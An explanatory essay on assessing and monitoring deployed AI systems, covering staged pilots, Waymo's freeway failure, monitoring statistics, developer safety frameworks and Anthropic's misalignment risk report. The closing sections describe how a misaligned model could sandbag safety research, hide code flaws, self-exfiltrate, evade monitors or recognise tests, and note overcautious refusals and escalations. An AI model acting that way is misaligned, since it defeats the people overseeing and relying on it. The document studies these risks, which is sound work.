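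Consent from the people at risk also matters. The FDA gives considerable weight to patients' willingness to take risks, because each patient can usually refuse the device. In another of its hypothetical examples, a brain implant for dementia carries an 8% risk of serious harm from surgery, and the people who could benefit most also face the risk for longest. The agency would probably still approve the implant, with a prominent warning, and leave the choice to patients and their doctors. By contrast, applicants for rent assistance usually can't refuse to let software rank their applications, and pedestrians can't opt out of encountering driverless cars.

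HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. A risk is tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it for its benefits and trusts that someone is controlling it properly, though some of the people exposed may object. The document reports that people are far less willing to put up with risks that others impose on them than with risks they choose, unless they consider the imposed risk negligible.

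The county's applicants didn't agree to the present process or its long backlog either, and asking everyone's permission to shorten it would leave urgent cases waiting. That is a good reason not to require unanimous consent, but an office should still offer a choice where it can. If clerks still handle some applications by hand, letting people opt out of the AI queue may take little extra work.

Abbas and colleagues go further and, by default, set fixed limits on harms to people who did not accept the risk. In a public service, these limits could cover nearly every harm, including a one-day delay, and leave little to weigh with the net-value formula. A better default would be to reserve fixed limits for serious harms and count trivial ones in the formula.

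### Harms that nobody can undo

Whether a harm is permanent can change which decision has the highest expected net benefit. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 500 units of permanent harm. Launching it now has an expected net benefit of 90 − 50 = 40. If the organisation could find out which outcome to expect by running a trial that reduces net benefit by 20 units, it would launch only a good system and could expect 90 − 20 = 70, so it should run the trial. But if it could notice the problem after launch and switch the system off after only 50 units of harm, launching immediately would have an expected net benefit of 90 − 5 = 85, so it should launch without the trial.

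This also explains the limits of the bus example. A commuter who picks the slower route loses five minutes and can take the other one tomorrow, so weak evidence is good enough. A patient considering a permanent implant needs stronger evidence, because a mistake is much harder to correct.

Switching off an AI system does not undo the harm it has already done. A family that loses its home because the system misread a date doesn't get it back when the county withdraws the system, and nobody can make leaked medical records private again. An assessor should therefore ask how much permanent harm could happen before anyone noticed the fault and stopped the system.

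### Precaution and cost-benefit reasoning

People who favour cost-benefit reasoning want to estimate every important effect and choose the option with the best expected result. People who favour precaution would hold back a system that might cause severe or permanent harm until there is good evidence that it won't, even if the estimates look favourable.

The best argument for weighing risks against benefits is that delay harms the people a useful system would have helped. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would also forbid keeping the present practice, because that might cause serious harm too.

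Supporters of precaution can answer that the two kinds of harm are often different. A hospital usually knows roughly how many cancers its present screening misses, and the number changes slowly. A new system could fail in a way nobody has seen, in every hospital at once. An organisation can reasonably treat a known, limited harm differently from one with no clear upper limit.

The argument for precaution is also strong, because the probabilities in a cost-benefit analysis may be little more than guesses, in which case a precise total gives false confidence. If the most important harm has never occurred, a small change in its estimated probability can reverse the conclusion, and the people making the estimate often want to launch the system.

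Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can reply that refusing a system also involves a guess that the danger is likely enough to justify losing the benefit. It is better to state that probability and let others challenge it. Assessors can also use a range of estimates instead of a single number, which HSE requires owners to do and describes as consistent with a precautionary approach. Suppose the owner of the chemical plant rejects a safeguard that costs £200,000, about 21.5 times the expected benefit. That is more than double the highest factor HSE considers likely. But if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the true ratio might be about 7, so the owner hasn't made a convincing case for leaving the safeguard out.

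Cost-benefit reasoning seems the better choice for harms that happen often enough to be counted and that an organisation can stop quickly, which includes much of the harm a screening tool or an office assistant could do. Precaution is more convincing when the harm would be very large and permanent and nobody can estimate its probability to within a factor of ten. Even then, it should require a plausible account of how the harm could happen, because anyone can imagine a disaster from any system. An organisation that refuses a system on these grounds should also say what evidence would change its mind, because a temporary precaution can otherwise become a permanent ban that nobody has justified.

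## Releasing in stages, monitoring and reopening the decision

An approval, like a ban, can easily remain in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. A committee that accepts the risk of a system relies on evidence about one version, used by certain people under certain conditions, and any of these can change within months. The evidence is also most limited when the committee decides, because nobody has yet seen the system handle a year of ordinary cases. An organisation can allow for this by approving the system for a fixed period and a limited number of people. It should also write down in advance what would make it extend, restrict or withdraw the approval.

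### Stages with conditions

For the medical practice that wants software to sort patients' messages, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | How the system runs | Condition for moving on | What would send it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | It sorts old and new messages, but staff don't see the results | It finds at least 270 of 300 dangerous messages from the practice's files | More than 30 misses |
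| Advice, for two months | Staff see the suggested order but still read every message the same day | Doctors read dangerous messages sooner than in the eight weeks before launch | Receptionists stop reading the bottom of the queue |
| Normal use, for six months | Staff leave routine messages until the next morning, and a doctor checks a random 10% of them | The senior doctor renews the approval | More dangerous messages wait overnight than before launch |

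Each stage tests something that the previous one couldn't. Shadow running measures the failure rate without exposing anyone to the failures. If the system misses 30 of the 300 messages, its true miss rate is probably no higher than 14%, just under the 15% the practice can tolerate. But shadow running can't show whether receptionists will start to trust the queue too much, so the practice needs the second stage.

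The trigger in the last row compares the system with the earlier process. Receptionists working alone miss 45 of every 100 dangerous messages, so a rule to switch the system off after a single missed heart attack could bring back a worse process.

The practice also has to choose its measures before it sees the results. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it raised more false alarms about Black defendants. The developer answered that the tool was fair by another standard, because a given score meant the same risk in every group. More monitoring could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what fairness required.

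### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI prescribing in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to temporarily not enforce certain licensing rules against a company while the company reports its results. The Utah Department of Commerce says the aim is to gather data for 12 months before permanently changing the law.

In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering an app that prescribes acne treatment. Patients photograph their faces and fill in their medical history, and the app scores the acne and chooses from eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how physician oversight decreases in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician has to approve each prescription in advance. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them every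 week. After that, the physician only has to check at least 10% of them once a month.

Nolla also has to meet conditions before each reduction in oversight. *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, says the app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time, and the app must never miss a "hard stop", meaning a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that pregnancy and a weakened immune system are among the grounds for exclusion, and that Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours.

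These conditions combine an average with a fixed limit, which suits the task. A physician who disagrees with the app may just prefer another cream, but giving a drug to someone who shouldn't have it is more serious. However, 100 patients are too few to test either condition well. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. If only ten of the 100 patients had a hard stop, an app that misses a quarter of such patients would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

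KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Nolla's chief medical adviser, the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If these included several hundred patients with known reasons for exclusion, they would be better evidence on hard stops than the first live stage. The small numbers are also easier to defend for acne creams than for most drugs, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

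The monthly check measures how well the app performs but protects few individual patients. If the app wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a sample of 100 would have less than a 10% chance of including a dangerous one. Under Utah's draft law of November 24, 2026, neither checking a sample nor checking after the output has reached the patient would count as "meaningful review", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). Companies could still run systems without such review, but only under a temporary agreement with the state.

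### What the first pilot has found so far

Doctronic, another company, has a longer record in Utah. Its system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs but may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) sets a 12-month term that can be extended once. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include how often physicians agree with the system. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so the state can stop the pilot without proving harm.

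Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months, when physicians still reviewed everything. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It declined to renew in the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of its escalations overly cautious. If that share applies to everything the system declined, overall agreement was about 85%. The two kinds of disagreement have very different consequences, since an unnecessary escalation wastes a physician's time but an unsuitable renewal may hurt the patient.

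Doctronic also reports that in 97% of cases at least one of two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information. This could raise the agreement rate but not lower it, so 91% is the fairer figure. The reviewers were the company's own physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the tuned version would need new evidence. If it renewed 80 of every 100 prescriptions instead of 72, the extra eight would be cases the present version classifies as doubtful. If physicians agreed with only 60% of those, overall agreement on renewals would fall from 91% to about 88%.

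Many doctors think the pilot should not move to lighter oversight on evidence of this kind. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that a physician was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer about the first phase, but the board also worried about the system working without a physician's approval. The American College of Physicians argued in a joint letter that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. Physicians who see the system's recommendation first may be inclined to accept it, and the physician and the system can both overlook the same problem.

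The plans for later phases are also not clear enough for people outside the pilot to tell whether the company has met the conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that a clinician would review renewals soon after the system issued them in phase two, and that random sampling would begin in phase three. Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would already be checking only 10% of cases in phase two. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives numbers of patients instead, with physicians reviewing the first 250 in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

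After about three months, the state published a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and the disagreements between the system and its supervising clinicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

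The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but the state should already be recording how long other patients wait for renewals and how often they run out of medicine. Without those figures, it will have trouble showing at the end of the pilot that the system improved anything.

The doctors' objections had some effect. The state dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, HealthDay reports, and Nolla met the licensing board before its own pilot began. A physician chosen by the board now oversees the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The state's October expansion also brought in outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

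### How many uses it takes to notice a change

A small stage limits how many people a bad system can hurt, but it also limits what the organisation can learn about rare harms. Suppose an update doubles the rate of a harm from one in 10,000 uses to two in 10,000, and the stage covers 10,000 uses. Even at the old rate, there would be a 26% chance of seeing two or more events, and at the doubled rate there would still be a 14% chance of seeing none.

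If events are independent, their number follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k events) = λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

where λ is the expected number. To set an alarm, the organisation can pick the smallest count that the old rate would reach only about 5% of the time or less. It can then calculate how often the doubled rate would reach that count:

| Uses | Expected events, old rate | Expected events, doubled rate | Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the doubling |
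|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 5% | 84% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 40 | 28 | 5% | 98% |

A clinic with 1,000 uses a day would need 100 days to reach 100,000, and by then the doubled rate would have caused ten extra harms on average. A service with a million uses a day would reach 100,000 in under two and a half hours. Small organisations that use the same software should therefore pool their reports, since none is likely to notice the change from its own reports alone.

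Another way to save time is to monitor a more common event that tends to precede the harm. Suppose clinicians overrule the system once in 100 uses, and the same update also doubles that rate. An alarm set at 16 overrulings would detect the change about 84% of the time after 1,000 uses. This works only while overrulings rise and fall with the harm. If clinicians become less attentive, overrulings could fall while patients get worse care.

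Frequent checking also produces false alarms. An organisation that ran the test on each month's 100,000 uses would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changed. The first alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, perhaps with tighter limits until it is finished. The organisation should require stronger evidence before withdrawing the system, unless the possible harm is so severe that even a small chance of it justifies stopping at once.

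### Waymo's average and its freeway failure

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a very good safety record on average but also a serious specific failure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

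On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Carscoops, November 2026).

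The 82% figure can be correct even if the cars are no safer than people on freeways. To see how, suppose that 2% of the miles were on freeways, that human drivers crash equally often per mile everywhere, and that Waymo's freeway crash rate equals theirs. Let the human rate be 1 and Waymo's rate on other roads be x. An 82% reduction overall means that

0.98x + 0.02 × 1 = 0.18

so x is about 0.163. The cars would have 84% fewer injury crashes on other roads and no improvement at all on freeways, and the average would still be 82%. The 2% is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any condition that makes up a small part of the total distance.

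The closure incidents also don't add to the count of injury crashes, because no one was injured. They are near misses, which are evidence of a hazard before it has caused harm. A car that drives into a closed stretch of freeway could hit a road worker, and an assessor who waited for that to happen would be relying on someone getting hurt to reveal the hazard. Many cars may also make the same mistake, since they run much the same software, whereas one human driver misreading a row of cones doesn't make other drivers more likely to misread it.

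Restricting the operating conditions was therefore a better response than ignoring the incidents or stopping the whole service. The known fault occurred on freeways, while most of the evidence of benefit probably came from other roads. In mid-November, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. If the company's estimate holds there, stopping the whole service would have led many passengers to ride in cars that crash more often.

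A narrower rule against driving into construction closures would have kept more of the service running, but it would have offered little protection because it relied on the cars to recognise a closure, and they had just failed to do so. The company can enforce a freeway ban from a map, and police can see whether a car is breaking it. However, the ban will lead some passengers to take slower routes or switch to human drivers on the freeway. Before lifting it, regulators should ask for tests on many kinds of closure, including ones with missing signs or a police officer directing traffic, because another hundred million miles of ordinary driving would provide little evidence about the fault.

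### What to monitor, and why organisations find it hard

Crashes are fairly easy to count. Many AI systems do harm that leaves no wreckage, and the people running them often don't know what to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, studied this problem. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the study known as NIST AI 800-4, held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers. Two researchers sorted the workshop comments by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The last column below gives possible measures for an app like Nolla's:

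| Category | NIST's question | A possible measure for an acne app |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Agreement with physicians, by skin tone and type of phone |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Prescriptions that never reach the pharmacy |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Patients who know that software chose their treatment |
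| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to use someone else's photographs |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Physician reviews completed on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Waiting times for patients with other skin diseases |

An assessor can use the list to find gaps in a monitoring plan. Many plans cover the first two categories because software can record their measures automatically. Human factors seem particularly neglected in research. They made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and the reverse was true for security.

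Participants often complained about the lack of trusted standards. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others didn't know which commercial monitoring tools had been assessed. Standard measures are hard to write because a measure that works well for a coding assistant may be useless for a therapy app. Monitoring can also invade privacy, since the conversations that would show a therapy app is harmful are the ones its users most want to keep secret.

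Information often doesn't reach the people who need it. A developer may not know how customers use its model, and those customers may not know how the model has changed. Incident databases use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. The problem could get worse in American hospitals. Nonalgorithmic reports that from December 28, 2026, certified health-record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how well it performs. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to obtain that information before they deploy a tool.

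Other obstacles are organisational. Companies add users faster than they can add reviewers, competition pushes them to release quickly, and qualified staff are expensive. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, lists open questions, including how often to monitor and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. The workshops collected opinions from people with an interest in the subject, so they can't show how common each obstacle is, and they didn't test whether any monitoring method reduces harm.

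### When the developer changes the system

AI developers update their products often, and an update can invalidate earlier evidence. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be slow and could discourage developers from fixing known faults. For medical devices, the FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in 2022, and the FDA explained how to write one in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024).

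A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make, such as retraining the model on images from a new scanner. A protocol sets out which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the model, what results the new version must achieve, and how users will learn about the update. The last part assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. A change outside the plan may need a new review, and the plan can't change the device's intended use.

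This turns part of the reassessment into a condition agreed in advance, like the conditions between stages of a release. It works best for changes whose effects a test can measure well. Suppose each updated version of a skin-photograph model must detect at least 90% of melanomas on a fixed test set before release. A developer could retrain the model ten times and release the version that happened to score highest, and the test set would gradually become a poor guide to how the model performs on new patients. The protocol should therefore require fresh test cases. It should also require separate results for each important group and specify how to restore the old version if the new one does worse in use.

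Recalls suggest that the first year after authorisation needs particular attention. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

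A recalled device may stay in use if the manufacturer can correct it with a software update. The share of devices with a recall (6%) also doesn't measure how many have serious faults, because a manufacturer that looks hard for problems may issue several recalls, while a device that nobody monitors will have none. For a buyer, a history of prompt recalls may be a better sign than an absence of recalls on an unmonitored device.

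### Updating the estimate of risk continually

Reassessing a system only at fixed dates leaves gaps, so some researchers want to update the risk estimate after every batch of new evidence. The basic method is Bayes' rule. Return to the harm whose normal rate is one in 10,000, and suppose the organisation initially sees a 10% chance that an update has doubled it. After 100,000 uses with k events, the evidence multiplies the odds of a doubling by

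2ᵏ × e^(−10)

With 16 events, this factor is about 3, so the probability that the harm rate has doubled rises from 10% to about 25%. With 20 events, the factor is about 48 and the probability rises to 84%. Sixteen events would set off the alarm in the earlier table, even though the harm rate would probably still be normal. The organisation could therefore investigate at 16 events and restrict the system at 20.

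Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a much more ambitious version. Their method runs alongside an AI system and repeatedly predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact, measures how far events differ from the prediction, infers what might explain the difference, and updates its own model. It attributes the risk to the data, the hardware and the AI model itself, and gives each a risk budget. When the estimated risk from one of these sources gets too high, the method can change how the system uses it, for instance by switching to another AI model.

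The method separates fast changes from slow ones. A busy Monday at the medical practice would alter the mix of messages for a few hours, while a faulty data feed would raise the risk week after week. Treating the two kinds of change differently could prevent many false alarms, and tracing a rise in risk to its source would show engineers where to look.

Under stated assumptions, Banerjee and Raju prove several results about the method, including limits on how long it takes to detect a problem and conditions under which risk stays within budget. They also give an illustrative example, but it is not a test on a system in real use. Nobody has yet shown that the assumptions hold in a hospital or on a road, or that the method would find problems sooner than simple counts of incidents.

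The method may also run into difficulties because it never observes harm directly and has to infer risk from behaviour that differs from its predictions. It could flag a sudden but harmless change and miss a system that had always treated one group badly. The three sources also leave out human oversight and the setting in which people use the system, though Banerjee and Raju say others could add them. Many of the failures in hospitals came from those missing parts, such as late blood tests and staff who ignored good advice.

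A more modest method they describe, prediction-powered risk monitoring, may be useful sooner. It combines many automatic judgements with a small number of checked cases, and it limits false alarms even when the organisation checks the results continually. The medical practice could have software grade every sorted message and a doctor grade 50 a week, then use the doctor's grades to correct for the software's mistakes.

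### Signs that monitoring won't work

Some monitoring plans are almost certain to fail, and an assessor can often spot them before launch. One sign is a missing baseline. An organisation that never measured its old process can't tell whether 20 harmful events in 100,000 uses is twice as many as before or half as many. It may keep a bad system because the number sounds small, or abandon a good one after a single frightening case.

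Unreported incidents are harder to spot, because they make the record look better. Suppose staff report only half of the harms in the earlier example. At the normal rate, the organisation would receive about five reports per 100,000 uses. If the true rate of harm doubled, it would receive about ten. An alarm set at 16 reports, on the assumption that staff report everything, would catch that doubling only 5% of the time instead of 84%.

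Doctronic's contract has a weakness of this kind. The company must report any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who falls ill after a renewal may go to a hospital that doesn't know about Doctronic. The state could look for such cases itself by comparing renewals with later hospital visits, while protecting patients' privacy. An organisation can also test its reporting by searching a random sample of records for harms and counting how many of those harms staff had reported.

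Finally, someone must be able to stop the system. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly. A duty to discontinue, like the one OMB places on federal agencies, helps only if a particular person can act on it quickly without losing their bonus. The organisation also needs a way to carry on without the system. If the medical practice has dismissed its receptionists, the senior doctor can't switch off the queue without leaving hundreds of messages unread.

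The practice could test whether it can manage without the system by switching it off on a few randomly chosen mornings each year. Patients might lose some benefit on those mornings, so a doctor should be on hand to help with the messages. The staff would also keep their skills, and the practice would get a fresh comparison between working with and without the system.

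## General-purpose models and outside review

A medical practice can plan for a morning without its software because it knows what the software does and what the receptionists would do instead. The developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what each customer uses the model for or what they would do without it. Customers use the same model to sort messages, draft contracts and search computer networks for weaknesses, and they will soon find uses that the developer hasn't thought of.

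Without a list of uses, the developer can't state an intended use or measure a benefit against a comparator. Some of the harms that worry developers most, such as a model helping someone build a new biological weapon, have never happened, so there are no past cases to count. The developer also does most of the assessment, although it has a strong financial interest in a favourable answer.

Large AI companies have responded by assessing what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. This approach covers much of the risk that an ordinary assessment would, but little of the benefit.

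### How developers' safety frameworks work

A developer's safety framework is a published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model gains them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* gave an early description of the idea. A company assesses the risks, sets thresholds in advance, commits to specific safeguards at each threshold, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

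A capability threshold describes something a model might become able to do. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's safeguards at that point include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and replies), limits on who can bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protection against theft of the model.

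Another threshold concerns models that speed up AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Suppose models normally improve as much in a year as they would from a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", the company does not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. If it reaches "Critical", the company also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

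Developers present their evidence in risk reports and safety cases. A risk report describes a company's models, the ways they could cause a catastrophe, the safeguards and the overall level of risk at a given date. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose under stated conditions. For instance, to argue that a model can't escape from a test environment, an engineer might claim that the environment has no route to the internet, that a monitor would detect any attempt to create one, and that staff could stop the model in time. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer who doubts the conclusion can check which claim is poorly supported. The reviewer also has to look for escape routes the engineer didn't list.

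Companies choose which dangers their frameworks cover. Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* traces how OpenAI treated persuasion, the risk that people will use models to change others' beliefs. OpenAI tracked this risk from December 2023 but dropped it in April 2025, when it limited the framework to harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In May 2026, a similar category, harmful manipulation, appeared in a separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown between those two dates. The severity threshold also gives concentrated harms priority over widespread ones. A model that cost a billion people $50 each would do $50 billion of damage and still fall below the threshold.

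Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends frequent revision. It argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough rules early and improve them. Karnofsky later co-wrote Anthropic's first report of this kind. Critics should then ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it resolves the open questions it lists.

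Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, worries that companies will revise a rule just when it would start to constrain them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. Both arguments are reasonable, and a company could largely satisfy both by revising its thresholds as often as it likes but judging each model by the version in force when it began testing that model.

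### Whether the frameworks measure benefit

OpenAI's deployment rule sets a condition on risk but doesn't require any benefit. Anthropic goes further and promises that its risk reports will explain its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. Its February 2026 report has about four pages on benefits, followed by less than a page on the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it.

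The August report also has a benefits section. According to Mowshowitz, it lists Anthropic's safeguards, support for some safety laws, research on models' character, published information and work on beneficial uses, and concludes that the company's continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. These may be real benefits, but they come from having Anthropic in the industry. The list doesn't show how much people gain from a particular model, or how much of that gain would remain if Anthropic released the model three months later or only to some customers.

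Anthropic could measure some of these effects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two examples in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it made them generally available. The partners used them to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems. A benefit assessment would compare the attacks this head start prevented with the useful work other customers couldn't do in those four months.

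Amodei's other example is the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. To miss very few dangerous requests, the classifiers also have to block many harmless ones, and biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are. As in a screening programme, Anthropic would have to say how many legitimate experiments it will accept blocking for each dangerous request it stops. Nobody can give an exact number, but the company could at least publish how often it blocks legitimate researchers and what they do instead.

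A count of refusals cannot replace such figures. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's example of a model that refuses every question about suicide and so fails the people who most need help.

### Marginal risk

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that people can already get similar help elsewhere. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what is already available:

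marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

The idea of a comparator also applies to harm. If a model's instructions for making a poison are no better than those in a library book, withholding the model may prevent very few poisonings.

The result depends on what the developer assumes other developers will do. Suppose three companies are about to release equally capable models. The yearly chance of a serious attack is 1% if none of them does, and 3% if at least one does, because an attacker needs only one model. Each company can correctly say that its own release adds no risk if the other two go ahead, but the three releases together triple the risk. A company should therefore publish the total risk as well as the risk its own release adds. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's August report with covering both.

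The argument works less well for harm that comes from a model's own behaviour. If each of the three models independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, releasing all three would create a total risk of about 3%. Each company would add about one percentage point whatever the others did, so it could not use the risk from their models to justify the risk from its own.

A leading company's release also changes what its rivals do. Anthropic's report acknowledges that other developers copy its models' outputs to train their own and use Claude in their research, and that Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. An estimate of marginal risk that treats the rest of the industry as fixed will miss these effects.

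Marginal risk is hard to estimate when the starting risk is unknown. Anthropic breaks the path to a catastrophe from a new biological weapon into steps. Mowshowitz reports that a given group has a 1% to 10% chance of trying to make such a weapon, an attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk per group of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50.

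If this is the risk without a new model, a model that doubles the chance of an attempt succeeding would add a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade. The lower figure might be acceptable in exchange for faster medical research, but the higher one would be very hard to justify. A range this wide is a good reason for caution. Testing the model alone would not narrow it much, because most of the uncertainty is about how many people would try and what they would do with a weapon.

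### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, covers the company's models as of July 15. One part deals with misalignment, which roughly means behaviour that a reasonable, fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that violates the principles the company trains its models to follow. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

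The assessment concentrates on Mythos 5 and a more capable model, known as Model 2, that Anthropic uses only internally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* sets out the argument. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as doing safety research badly on purpose, hiding flaws in code to help a later model, or copying itself to outside computers. It then divides misalignment into three kinds and breaks each down like this:

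risk = likelihood × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards miss

Anthropic's ratings are as follows:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | One low rating for likelihood and harm together | See likelihood | Low |

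This is the same kind of calculation as a scenario table, but with words instead of numbers, and readers can't multiply words. If "low" means 1 in 100, two low factors multiply to 1 in 10,000, but if it means 1 in 10,000, they multiply to 1 in 100 million.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at secretly getting around Anthropic's oversight. If that is true, a clean record is reassuring. Suppose a model initially has a 10% chance of being severely misaligned, and a well-behaved model always has a clean record. If a misaligned model had only a 5% chance of keeping its record clean, a clean record would cut the probability of misalignment to about 0.6%. If it could hide its behaviour well enough to have a 90% chance of a clean record, the probability would fall only to about 9%. Any test result is also weaker evidence when a model can recognise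 tests.

Anthropic also argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try something harmful many times, so monitors would catch it at least once. If monitors had a 10% chance of catching each of 50 independent attempts, they would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. But they might catch none if all 50 attempts took place somewhere the monitors didn't cover.

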